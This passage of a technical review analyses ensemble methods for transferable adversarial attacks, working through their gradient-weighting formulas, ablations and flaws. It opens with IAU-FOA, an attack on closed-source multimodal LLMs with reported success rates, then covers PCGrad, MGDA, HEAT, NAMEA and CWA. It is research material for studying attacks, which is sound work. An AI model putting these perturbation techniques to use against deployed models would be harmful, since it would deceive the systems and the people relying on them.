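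*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, extended version called IAU-FOA. It uses five encoders, loosens the matching of local details, and crafts the perturbation on five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. In August 2026 it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five commercial models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, while the best earlier attack in the comparison reached 45.2%.

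IAU-FOA computes its weights from a similarity score $A_k$, which rises as the attack succeeds:

$$q_k = \frac{A_k^{\text{now}}}{A_k^{\text{previous}}}, \qquad w_k = K\,\frac{e^{q_k}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}} .$$

The formula looks almost the same as before, but it uses a similarity instead of a loss, so encoders that improve quickly now get more weight rather than less. Jia and colleagues don't include this reversal in their list of ways the new attack extends FOA-Attack.

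The ratio is also a noisy measure of progress because the "previous" evaluation may have used a different copy of the image within the same step. For example, if the attack compares a copy at half brightness with one at a quarter, an encoder that performs poorly on dark images would seem to have improved. The paper acknowledges that such differences between copies affect the score.

IAU-FOA does come with the best test of a weighting rule in any of these papers. It keeps everything else fixed and compares four rules on 100 pairs of images and six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

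| Weighting rule | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 80.0 |
| Random | 81.7 |
| Proportional to current similarity | 83.2 |
| Ratio of current to previous similarity | 85.5 |

All four rules need the same number of gradient computations, so extra computation can't explain the dynamic rule's 5.5-point gain over equal weights. The dynamic rule also did at least as well as equal weights on all six models, tying on Gemini 3.5 Flash and leading by 10 points on Claude Opus 4.8.

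I would still be cautious about the size of the gain.

With 100 image pairs, the standard error on a single model is about 4 points. Averaging over six models reduces this, but by less than six independent samples would, because every model sees the same pairs. Scores also varied with the number of local clusters. With 6, 8 and 10 clusters, the full attack scored 82.2%, 79.3% and 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs each. Going from 10 clusters to 8 lowered the score more than removing the dynamic weights did, and the uneven sequence is probably partly due to chance. Jia and colleagues adopted 10 clusters because it scored highest, which favours the full attack over variants that were not tuned this way.

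The judge's average similarity score also changed much less than the success rate, rising from 0.646 with equal weights to 0.659 with dynamic weights. An image counts as a success once its score reaches 0.5, so small changes in the scores of borderline images can produce a larger change in the success rate.

Random weights did slightly better than equal ones, even though they carry no information about the encoders. Either the difference is noise or varying the weights itself helps, perhaps by keeping the image from fitting one fixed combination of encoders. If varying the weights helps, random weighting is the fair baseline for the dynamic rule, and the rule's lead falls to 3.8 points.

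FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA use different encoders and targets, so favouring slow encoders might work better in FOA-Attack and favouring fast ones in IAU-FOA. Running IAU-FOA with the ratio inverted would test this, but the four-way comparison doesn't include that control. If favouring the slow encoders worked equally well, IAU-FOA's gain could not come from favouring the fast ones.

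## Combining conflicting gradients into one direction

A weighted average of gradients can raise some surrogates' losses while lowering another's, whichever rule sets the weights. AdaEA, by Chen and colleagues, avoids some of these cases with a filter that freezes pixels on which the surrogates disagree. Other attacks try to merge the gradients into one direction that raises every surrogate's loss. Many of their tools come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as labelling objects and judging distances, and the tasks' gradients can also conflict. The same algebra applies to both problems, although training lowers losses and an attack raises them.

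These tools assume that the step follows the merged gradient itself. Most attacks on classifiers use only its sign, so a sophisticated rule can produce the same step as plain averaging.

### Two rules from multi-task learning

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed projecting conflicting gradients, or PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

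$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1 .$$

The new $g_1'$ is perpendicular to $g_2$, so a small step along it leaves the second loss unchanged. PCGrad then combines the two projected gradients. If the original gradients don't conflict, PCGrad doesn't project them.

With more than two gradients, PCGrad projects each one against the others in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general. The random order also matters considerably in practice, and the paper suggests from this that removing the "conflicting" part may not always be right.

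The other rule is the multi-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), due to Désidéri. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, applied it to adversarial images. MGDA considers every possible weighted average of the gradients, a set called their convex hull, and picks the shortest vector in it:

$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k g_k, \qquad w = \arg\min_{w}\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad w_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1 .$$

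The shortest vector $v$ satisfies $v \cdot g_k \ge \|v\|^2$ for every surrogate $k$. If some surrogate violated this, moving a little weight to it would give a shorter vector. A small enough step along $v$ therefore raises every loss, unless $v$ is zero, in which case no direction raises all the losses to first order.

### The same step from three different gradients

For an image with two pixel values, two surrogates might have gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. These gradients conflict, and the first is about seven times as long as the second.

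| Rule | Merged gradient | Inner product with (10, 0) | Inner product with (−1, 1) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (4.5, 0.5) | 45 | −4 | (1, 1) |
| PCGrad | (2.5, 3) | 25 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| MGDA | (0.08, 0.90) | 0.82 | 0.82 | (1, 1) |

A small step along the plain average lowers the second model's loss, while a small step along the PCGrad or MGDA gradient raises both losses. But all three merged gradients have the same sign, so a sign update moves the image in the same direction, $(1, 1)$, and removes the advantage PCGrad and MGDA were designed to provide. The inner product of this direction with the second model's gradient, $(-1, 1)$, is zero, so that model's loss doesn't change to first order.

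To see when the rule does matter, it helps to write PCGrad as a set of weights. If two gradients have cosine $-c$, with $c > 0$, the projected gradients add up to

$$g_1' + g_2' = \Big(1 + c\,\frac{\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|}\Big)g_1 + \Big(1 + c\,\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_2\|}\Big)g_2 .$$

For two surrogates, then, PCGrad is another weighted sum that gives the shorter gradient more weight. If the gradients are equally long, the weights are equal, so PCGrad points in the same direction as plain averaging however badly the gradients conflict.

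Where both gradients have the same sign for a pixel value, the combined gradient keeps that sign under any positive weights. Where the signs differ, the gradient with the larger weighted magnitude determines the sign. In the example, the gradients for the first pixel value are 10 and −1, so the second model would need more than ten times the weight of the first to reverse the sign. PCGrad gives it 5.5 times the weight and MGDA gives it 9.2 times, so neither method reverses the sign.

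If we add a third pixel value with gradients of 2 and −1, plain averaging raises it, while PCGrad and MGDA both lower it. Lowering it changes the sign step's first-order effect on the second model from −1 to +1 and reduces its effect on the first from 12 to 8. The rules are designed to produce this tradeoff, which occurs only at pixel values where the surrogates disagree and their gradients are close enough in size for the new weights to change the sign of the combined gradient.

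Momentum can also bring the difference back, because a larger merged value can outweigh an older value of the opposite sign in MI-FGSM's running total. If that total is $(0, -0.3)$ in the two-pixel example, plain averaging adds 0.1 to the second value after rescaling and leaves it negative, while PCGrad adds 0.55 and makes it positive.

### How often the rule should matter

The surrogate gradients in the literature are mostly close to perpendicular, so PCGrad changes their sum very little. For example, if two gradients have a cosine of −0.03 and one is three times as long as the other, PCGrad gives the longer one a weight of 1.01 and the shorter one a weight of 1.09. If the gradient values follow a bell curve, these weights change the sign of the combined gradient at less than 1% of pixel values.

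MGDA, by contrast, weights perpendicular gradients in proportion to $1/\|g_k\|^2$. A gradient that is a third as long as another gets nine times the weight, so it contributes three times as much to the merged gradient. The shortest gradient therefore dominates instead of the longest. Under the same assumptions, about 30% of signs change.

Yu and colleagues didn't think that conflict alone was harmful. They expected trouble when gradients conflict, differ greatly in length and lie in a region where the loss curves sharply, since the average then overestimates the gain on one task and underestimates the damage to another. One of the conditions in their theorem for PCGrad to beat ordinary gradient descent on a given step is

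$$\cos(g_1,g_2) \le -\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}.$$

The worked example meets this condition, with −0.71 on the left and −0.28 on the right. At a cosine of −0.03, one gradient would have to be about 67 times as long as the other to meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it applies to steps along the gradient rather than along its sign. Still, it suggests that PCGrad was designed for much stronger conflicts than surrogates usually show.

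### Small gains from removing conflict

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tested a method closely related to PCGrad. They compared each surrogate's gradient with the mean of the others and, if the cosine was negative, projected away the conflicting part before averaging. They ran MI-FGSM for 10 steps on four convolutional surrogates and attacked two convolutional networks and two transformers.

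Adding the projection to attacks that average probabilities, logits or losses raised the average success rate by 1.9, 1.3 and 1.3 points, respectively, with no extra gradient computations. These gains are probably real, because the default test set has 10,000 images, but other choices mattered more. The best of the three ways of averaging beat the worst by 9.9 points. Giving each surrogate its own random transformation of the image, instead of using the same one for all of them, added 4.2 points to the best.

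Bui and colleagues compared the multi-task rules directly. They attacked four CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on adversarial images to resist attack, using 100 sign steps and a perturbation cap of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that fooled all four classifiers. The CAGrad rule comes from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*.

| Rule | Four different architectures | Four ResNet-18 networks |
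|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21 | 28.17 |
| PCGrad | 28.25 | 28.30 |
| CAGrad | 30.23 | 35.22 |
| MGDA | 25.16 | 32.50 |
| Task-oriented MGDA | 38.01 | 41.01 |

PCGrad is indistinguishable from equal weights in both columns, as expected if conflicts are rare, weak or between gradients of similar length. MGDA helps with four similar networks but hurts with four different ones, where the harm comes from giving shorter gradients more weight. EfficientNet's gradients had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.3 to 7.4 for the other three, and MGDA gave it 53% of the weight. Success on EfficientNet rose from 47.0% to 56.1%, but success on GoogLeNet fell from 48.4% to 37.1%.

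A short gradient can still be worth favouring if it belongs to a model that the attack hasn't yet fooled. Bui and colleagues saw this in a different task, where one perturbation had to work on several photographs at once. In the groups they inspected, the attack was still failing on most of the photographs with the shortest gradients. MGDA gave those photographs more weight and raised the success rate from 30.3% to 35.9% with groups of eight.

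Their own method, task-oriented MGDA, doesn't rely on that coincidence. It checks which surrogates the current image already fools and penalises any weight on them. With $F$ for the fooled surrogates and $U$ for the number not yet fooled, it minimises

$$\Big\|\sum_{k} w_k g_k\Big\|^2 + \lambda\Big[\sum_{k\in F} w_k^2 + \frac{1}{U}\Big(\sum_{k\in F} w_k\Big)^2\Big].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary MGDA, and a very large $\lambda$ puts all the weight on the surrogates that still resist the attack. The attack computes the weights from inner products of gradients it already has, so it needs no extra gradient computations.

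Most of the 10-point gain over equal weights seems to come from concentrating on resistant surrogates. Min-max weighting, which does this without using the angles between gradients, achieved more than three quarters of that gain, reaching 35.75% on the four different architectures. On CIFAR-100, equal weights scored 55.9%, min-max weighting 63.7% and task-oriented MGDA 64.9%.

These successes were measured on the surrogates. To test transfer, Bui and colleagues crafted images on a ResNet-18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet and tried them on other groups of networks. Every target group contained at least one of the three surrogates, so none of the tests measured transfer alone. Task-oriented MGDA raised the success rate from 31.7% to 41.0% on the surrogates, but by only 0.1 to 1.7 points on groups of three that contained just one surrogate. An attack can evidently become much better at fooling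 its whole ensemble while improving little against other networks.

### Making the gradients perpendicular

In a physical attack, the designer controls only the pattern painted or printed on a real object. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, designed camouflage that hides a car from object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture. They argue that having so few adjustable values worsens conflicts between surrogates, and that these conflicts are local. For example, two detectors' gradients may point in opposite directions on the car door but in similar directions on the roof.

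Their rule, orthogonal gradient alignment (OGA), therefore splits the 512 by 512 texture into patches of 16 by 16 and merges the gradients separately in each. Let the columns of $G$ be the surrogates' gradients within one patch. OGA computes the table of their inner products, $M = G^\top G$, decomposes it as $M = V\Sigma V^\top$, and replaces the gradients with

$$\tilde G = \sqrt{\bar\lambda}\; G\,V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top ,$$

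where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The new gradients are perpendicular to one another and all have length $\sqrt{\bar\lambda}$. OGA then adds them up, with larger weights for the detectors that are harder to fool.

This removes conflict and dominance among the new gradients but doesn't guarantee anything about the original ones. For example, with equal weights and the gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$, which point in nearly opposite directions, the merged direction still lowers the second model's loss. Because the new gradients are always perpendicular, the length of their weighted sum depends on the weights and the original lengths, not on the angles between the original gradients. Strong conflict between surrogates therefore doesn't shorten the merged gradient or make the attack take smaller steps, contrary to what Liu and colleagues say.

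The reported gains are still large when the surrogates perform different tasks. One test combined a detector with a segmentation network, which assigns a label to every pixel. The table gives scores on hidden networks, and a lower score means a stronger attack. The score is average precision for detectors and the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the car for segmentation networks.

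| Hidden network | Clean car | Plain sum | OGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dino-C (detector) | 80.7 | 37.4 | 24.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN (detector) | 89.8 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| SAN (segmentation) | 84.4 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| MaskFormer (segmentation) | 85.1 | 36.6 | 27.1 |

It is hard to know how much of this comes from changing the angles, because OGA also equalises the gradients' lengths and reweights the surrogates. A detection loss and a segmentation loss can have very different scales, so a plain sum may follow the larger gradient, and the comparison doesn't include a sum with equalised lengths.

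Working patch by patch seems to help. Against hidden convolutional detectors, OGA's success rate was 71.0% when it treated the whole texture as one patch and 82.1% with patches of 16 by 16. Optimisation time rose from 1.27 to 1.89 seconds. Patches of 8 by 8 took 5.23 seconds and were no better.

### HEAT: shared directions from a matrix decomposition

*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* introduces an attack called HEAT, which looks for directions that the surrogates' gradients have in common. It stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as

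$$G = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in pixel space, the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the gradients lies along it, and $u_i$ gives each surrogate's signed contribution to it. HEAT keeps just enough of the largest singular values to make up 70% of their total, adds up the corresponding $\sigma_i v_i$, and takes one sign step along the sum to reach a trial image. It then computes every surrogate's gradient at the trial image, multiplies each by two weights, and updates the real image using the sign of the weighted sum.

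Replacing $u_i$ and $v_i$ with $-u_i$ and $-v_i$ leaves $G$ unchanged, so the decomposition alone does not determine which direction along $v_i$ raises the losses. HEAT's formulas and pseudocode give no rule for choosing it.

Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 illustrate the effect. The two directions are $g_1 - g_2$ and $g_1 + g_2$, suitably scaled, and the 70% threshold keeps both. The larger singular value belongs to $g_1 - g_2$, the direction on which the surrogates disagree completely. Depending on the arbitrary signs, the sum of the two terms is proportional to $g_1$, $g_2$, $-g_1$ or $-g_2$, so the "shared" direction is one surrogate's gradient or its exact opposite. Flipping each $v_i$ to agree with the mean gradient would rule out the opposites, but the result would still be a single surrogate's gradient.

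This does less harm than it might, because HEAT uses the direction only to choose the trial image. The final update uses true gradients, which point towards higher loss. If the trial step goes the wrong way, HEAT still measures those gradients only one step from the current image.

**The first set of weights** comes from the same kind of trial images as AdaEA's, but HEAT scores surrogate $m$ by

$$\rho_m = \sum_{j\neq m}\frac{\log L_j(x_m)}{L_j(x_j)},$$

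where $L_j(x_m)$ is surrogate $j$'s loss on the image made with surrogate $m$'s gradient. (The published version adds a tiny constant to each loss.) HEAT divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get the weights.

The logarithm is risky here because it is negative whenever the loss is below 1, that is, whenever surrogate $j$ still gives the correct label a probability above 37%. This should be common early in an attack. If all the scores are negative, dividing by their sum makes the weights positive but reverses the ranking. Scores of −0.5 and −2 become weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the surrogate whose gradient transfers worse gets more weight. If the scores have mixed signs, a surrogate can receive a negative weight, and the attack then minimizes that surrogate's loss.

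**The second set of weights** combines each surrogate's loss on the shared trial image with an alignment factor:

$$A_m = \frac{1}{\text{average cosine of } m\text{'s gradient with the others}} .$$

The formula gives smaller factors to surrogates with more similar gradients, although the paper says they get larger ones. An average cosine of 0.02 gives a factor of 50, but one of 0.05 gives only 20. The formula is also unstable near zero, where most measured cosines lie, and a slightly negative average gives a large negative factor.

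HEAT then turns the losses and the alignment factors into shares, computes $-s\log s$ for each share $s$, adds the two results for each surrogate, and uses the reciprocal of the total as the weight. This is meant to give more weight to surrogates with large contributions, on the reasoning that they have low entropy. But $-s\log s$ is largest at a share of about 0.37 and falls towards zero on both sides. With four surrogates the average share is 0.25, so at a temperature of 1, which leaves the shares unchanged, a larger share usually means less weight. For example, if the alignment shares are equal and the loss shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the weights are 0.29, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.23, which slightly favours the surrogate with the lowest loss. In this range the entropy also undoes the extra weight that the alignment factor gives to dissimilar gradients.

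### What HEAT gains

HEAT's experiments use AdaEA's four default surrogates, a perturbation cap of 8/255 and 10 steps of the plain iterative attack. Compared with plain averaging, HEAT raised the average success rate over eight hidden networks from 12.96% to 40.31% on CIFAR-10, from 53.29% to 61.63% on CIFAR-100, and from 18.37% to 44.11% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 baseline is less than half of what Chen and colleagues reported for these surrogates.

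On CIFAR-10, adding the singular-vector step to plain averaging raised the average from 12.96% to 31.72%. The first set of weights brought it to 36.70% and the second to 40.31%. Within the second set, the alignment factor added only 1.2 points once the loss factor was in place. More than two thirds of the total gain therefore comes from the singular-vector step, whose signs are unresolved. Either the code chooses the signs in a way the formulas don't mention, or computing the gradients at a slightly displaced image helps regardless of the direction. The ablation doesn't include the obvious control, a trial step along the plain average gradient.

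As with AdaEA, the baseline ensemble may have been badly balanced. The table lists CIFAR-10 success rates (%) on three convolutional and three transformer targets.

| Attack | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| HEAT | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 35.8 | 47.0 |
| Plain averaging | 2 transformers | 32.8 | 43.7 |
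| HEAT | 2 transformers | 33.7 | 58.2 |

Dropping the two convolutional surrogates gives plain averaging most of HEAT's improvement and halves its gradient computations from four per step to two. HEAT with four surrogates needs eight gradient computations and 16 extra forward passes per step. In the last row, HEAT gains 14.5 points on transformer targets, which balance between architectures can't explain, but with those surrogates it hardly improves on plain averaging against convolutional networks.

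Momentum also narrows the gap between HEAT and plain averaging. In a test with slightly different targets, HEAT led by 28.6 points with the plain iterative attack and by 18.5 points with MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. Plain averaging with momentum scored 44.6%, almost the same as HEAT without it (45.4%).

### NAMEA: gradients from the parts a model ignores

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) began by using Grad-CAM, which estimates which regions of an image support a network's answer, to find the regions that ResNet-18 relies on. They then covered those regions with noise. The accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by no more than about 10%. They concluded that the regions convolutional networks ignore are probably the ones transformers use, and vice versa.

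Their attack, NAMEA, tries to use both. Each of its 10 outer steps runs two inner loops of 16 steps, and both start from the current image:

1. The first loop picks one surrogate at a time, computes its gradient on the whole working image and takes a sign step.
2. The second loop uses the same sequence of surrogates. Before computing each gradient, it covers the regions that the chosen surrogate attends to with random noise.
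3. NAMEA adds the two final gradients, after removing the attended regions from the second one, and updates the real image.

If $\mathbb{M}$ is a mask with value 1 in the attended regions and 0 elsewhere, the merged gradient is

$$g = g_{\text{first}} + g_{\text{second}} \odot (1 - \mathbb{M}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. NAMEA also rescales gradients inside the networks during the second loop. It strengthens the middle layers of convolutional networks and weakens the channels with small gradients in transformers.

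Zou and colleagues describe the first loop as using the attended regions, but its formula has no mask, so it uses the entire image. They also describe the merging as meta-learning, a family of methods that train on some tasks to do better on others, and call the loops meta-training and meta-testing. The merging is actually an addition, and the loops are quite loosely linked, because the second takes only attention maps from the first and doesn't continue from the image the first produced.

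The formulas also take each final gradient from whichever surrogate the loop picked last, rather than combining the surrogates' conflicting gradients in a single step. Surrogates picked earlier affect that gradient only by moving the working image. With the plain iterative attack, one outer step therefore follows a single surrogate's gradients at a distant point, and the next may follow another's.

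On ImageNet, with the same four surrogates and cap as HEAT, the average success rates in per cent were:

| Base attack | Transformer targets: plain averaging | Transformer targets: NAMEA | Convolutional targets: plain averaging | Convolutional targets: NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 20.3 | 46.7 | 27.6 | 51.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 39.3 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 63.2 |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 50.0 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.7 |

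These are averages over nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, and unlike HEAT's gains, they hold up well on stronger base attacks. But the two loops compute 320 gradients per image, compared with 40 for plain averaging, and the attention maps require further computation. Zou and colleagues measured 0.91 seconds per image for NAMEA and 0.03 for plain averaging.

The ablations give some support to using unattended regions. Removing the second loop lowered the average success rate by 9.2 points, removing the first by 7.4, and removing the rescaling by 2. The first two drops partly reflect lost computation, since each loop accounts for half of the 320 gradients. A better control keeps the second loop but replaces the noise mask with random shuffling and rotation of image blocks. NAMEA beat this version, so the mask adds something beyond a second, altered copy of the image. The merging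 method mattered less, as NAMEA's masked sum beat a simple average of the two gradients by about 2.7 points.

The explanation for why NAMEA works is less well supported. If the regions that convolutional networks ignore could stand in for the ones transformers use, NAMEA should do particularly well with only convolutional surrogates and transformer targets. In that test it fooled transformers 13.4% of the time, compared with 11.3% for AdaEA, the best of the other methods. The mixed ensemble had reached 46.7% with the same base attack, so the unattended regions were a poor substitute for including a transformer among the surrogates. NAMEA also leads plain averaging by 18 to 25 points over all 17 targets, depending on the base attack. Losing the 9.2 points from the second loop would still leave at least about half of that lead, which requires only an inner loop that visits the surrogates one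 at a time and no unattended regions.

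## Visiting surrogates one at a time or at random

NAMEA, SVRE and SMER have an inner loop that visits the surrogates one at a time, and all three beat plain averaging. Other attacks rely mainly on such visits, without a variance correction or a rule for merging gradients. Some take a step on each surrogate in turn, while others draw a few surrogates at random from a larger pool. These visits might help because small steps on different models lead to images where the models' gradients agree, or because the attacker can use more models for the same amount of computation. The evidence supports the first explanation for some attacks and the second for others.

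### Early serial and sampled attacks

Attacking one surrogate at a time began as a way to save computation. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) creates many slightly altered copies of one network and attacks a single copy at each step, which avoids computing a gradient for every copy.

In *A New Ensemble Adversarial Attack Powered by Long-term Gradient Memories*, Che, Borji and colleagues (2019) split up to 48 surrogates into groups of four and attacked the groups in series because they were short of graphics memory. Each group gets up to 20 steps, starting from the image that the previous group produced. The attack also carries over a running average of old gradients. This average counts as much as the new gradient in the first step on a new group, and its weight falls to about 0.11 by the twentieth step.

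Tests of the serial attack used networks that output a whole image, such as a map of where people are likely to look, rather than classifiers. For one hidden network, the correlation between its map and the true one was 0.77 on clean images. The serial attack lowered this correlation by 0.42 with five groups of surrogates, compared with 0.29 for an ensemble attack with momentum. But the serial attack also targets the networks' intermediate layers and adapts its step size to each pixel, so visiting the surrogates in series may explain only part of its advantage.

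Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, introduced random sampling from a pool. Each outer step of their attack, MGAA, works as follows:

1. Draw $n+1$ surrogates at random from a pool of ten.
2. Make a working copy of the image and take $L$ sign steps on the averaged logits of the first $n$ surrogates.
3. Compute the last surrogate's gradient at the point the copy has reached, and apply the resulting sign step to the real image.

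The last surrogate stands in for the hidden target. The main experiments use 40 outer steps, $n = 5$, and $L = 5$ or 8. In targeted attacks with random resizing and padding, MGAA raised the average success rate on five hidden models from 19.4% to 47.9%. In untargeted attacks, its gains on six hidden models were only 2.6 to 4.0 points, partly because plain averaging already fooled several of them almost every time.

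With $L = 8$, an MGAA step takes 41 gradient computations, while a step of plain averaging over the pool takes ten. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared 10 steps of MGAA with 40 steps of plain averaging, which take nearly the same time. They report that MGAA still had higher success rates, so extra computation can't explain all of its advantage.

The gain depends on how far the working copy moves. With $L = 1$, MGAA averaged 92.0% on the six hidden models, while plain averaging scored 92.1% with the same base attack. With $L = 8$, MGAA reached 94.7%. Sampling different surrogates saved computation (240 gradient computations instead of 400), but MGAA did better than plain averaging only with the longer look-ahead.

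### Why successive steps favour agreement

Suppose an attack moves the image by $\beta g_a$, a step along surrogate $a$'s gradient, and then takes a step of the same kind on surrogate $b$. Write $H_b$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $b$'s loss, which describes how $b$'s gradient changes as the image moves. After the first step, $b$'s gradient is approximately $g_b + \beta H_b g_a$, so the two steps together move the image by

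$$\beta(g_a + g_b) + \beta^2 H_b\, g_a .$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\beta^2 H_a g_b$. If the order is random, the average move is

$$\beta(g_a+g_b) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\big(H_b\,g_a + H_a\,g_b\big) = \beta(g_a+g_b) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\nabla(g_a\cdot g_b).$$

The first part raises the sum of the two losses. The second part moves the image towards places where the two gradients have a larger inner product and so agree more.

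Suppose an image has two pixel values, $u$ and $v$, and surrogates $a$ and $b$ have losses $J_a = u$ and $J_b = uv$. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(v, u)$, and their inner product is $v$, so they agree more as $v$ grows. At $u = v = 0$, the average gradient has no $v$ component. But a gradient step of size 0.1 on $J_a$ moves the image to $u = 0.1$, where the gradient of $J_b$ is $(0, 0.1)$, and a step of the same size on $J_b$ then raises $v$ by 0.01. In the opposite order, $v$ stays at 0, so the average increase over the two orders is 0.005.

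Yuan and colleagues use a similar expansion to explain MGAA. The extra term is an inner product, which also grows when the gradients get longer, though they interpret it as cosine similarity. MGAA's update contains only the $H_b g_a$ half of the term because the attack doesn't differentiate through the look-ahead steps. The surrogates swap roles at random, so the updates include both halves on average.

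Plain averaging gets some of the same benefit, though. Two steps of size $\beta$ along the mean gradient move the image by

$$\beta(g_a+g_b) + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\nabla(g_a\cdot g_b) + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\nabla\big(\|g_a\|^2+\|g_b\|^2\big).$$

The alignment term is half as strong here, and it approaches full strength if the attack divides the same distance into many smaller steps. Even then, separate visits lack the final term, which pulls the image towards places where each surrogate's loss is steep. They may therefore help at least as much by keeping the image in flatter regions as by making the gradients agree.

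The expansion holds only for small steps along the gradient itself. MGAA takes sign steps, and its working copy can move a pixel value by 8 units, while SMER's working copy can move one as far as the cap. At such distances, the expansion may give the right intuition, but it can't prove that the attack increases agreement.

### The Common Weakness Attack

Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind AdaEA, designed the Common Weakness Attack (CWA) to increase agreement and flatness together. An outer step of the version with momentum has three parts:

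1. **Flatness step.** Compute the gradient of the loss on the averaged logits and take a small step that lowers the loss:
$$x^{0} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t - r\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\}.$$
2. **Inner loop.** Go through the surrogates $i = 1, \dots, K$. Rescale each gradient to length 1, add it to an inner running total, and move:
$$\hat m \leftarrow \mu\hat m + \frac{\nabla J_i(x^{i-1})}{\|\nabla J_i(x^{i-1})\|_2}, \qquad x^{i} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x^{i-1} + \beta\,\hat m\}.$$
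3. **Outer step.** Add the total displacement to the outer momentum and move the real image:
$$m \leftarrow \mu m + (x^{K} - x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\}.$$

The flatness step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. In an attack, the step favours a final image that still fools the surrogates after a small disturbance. With $K$ surrogates, the flatness step and the inner loop each take $K$ gradient computations, so an outer step takes $2K$, twice as many as plain averaging.

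The published settings are $\mu = 1$, $r = 16/255/15$, $\alpha = 16/255/5$ and $\beta = 50$. This $\beta$ is so large that clipping must cut off much of even the first inner step. A gradient of length 1 has a root-mean-square value of $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0026$ per pixel value, and multiplying by 50 gives about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 33 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is twice the cap. Later steps tend to be larger still, because the pseudocode never resets the inner running total.

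This matters because the proof that the inner loop raises the cosines between gradients applies as $\beta$ approaches zero. The proof also averages over different orders of the surrogates, while the pseudocode uses a fixed order. Its other approximation, dropping a term proportional to the cosine itself, seems harmless because that term is small when the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

### A bound that doesn't depend on angles

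CWA's theory holds that an image transfers better when it is close to every surrogate's own optimum. To connect this with gradient agreement, Chen and colleagues state an upper bound. If $p_i$ is surrogate $i$'s optimum nearest to the image $x$, and $H_i$ describes the curvature there, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|x-p_i\|^2 \le -\frac{2M}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j, \qquad M = \max_i \|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2 .$$

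The left side is an average of squared distances and can't be negative, so the inequality can hold only if the inner products sum to zero or less. If the surrogates' gradients all agreed, which is the goal of CWA, the right side would be negative and the inequality would be false.

The proof in the appendix shows where the problem comes from. In the quadratic approximation $x - p_i = H_i^{-1}g_i$, so each squared distance is at most $M\|g_i\|^2$. The proof then expands the sum of squared lengths:

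$$\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 = \Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 - 2\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j .$$

Next it sets $\sum_i g_i = 0$, on the grounds that the image is the optimum of the whole ensemble. This gives the stated bound, but only for images where the gradients cancel exactly. An attack under a cap will usually stop at the edge of the allowed range, where the gradients need not cancel.

Even where the gradients do cancel, the bound doesn't justify making them agree. Their inner products then always sum to $-\frac12\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$, so the only way to raise that sum is to shorten the gradients. With two surrogates, for example, the cosine stays at −1 until both gradients vanish. CWA is designed to raise the cosine, which doesn't depend on length. Before the substitution, the bound was $M\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$, which depends only on the gradients' lengths and the number of surrogates.

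CWA's flatness step loosens the bound that its other part is meant to tighten, because $M$ comes from the inverse of the curvature and so grows as the loss becomes flatter. The theory also assumes that curvature and distance to the optimum are uncorrelated, even though $x - p_i = H_i^{-1}g_i$ makes the distance depend on the curvature.

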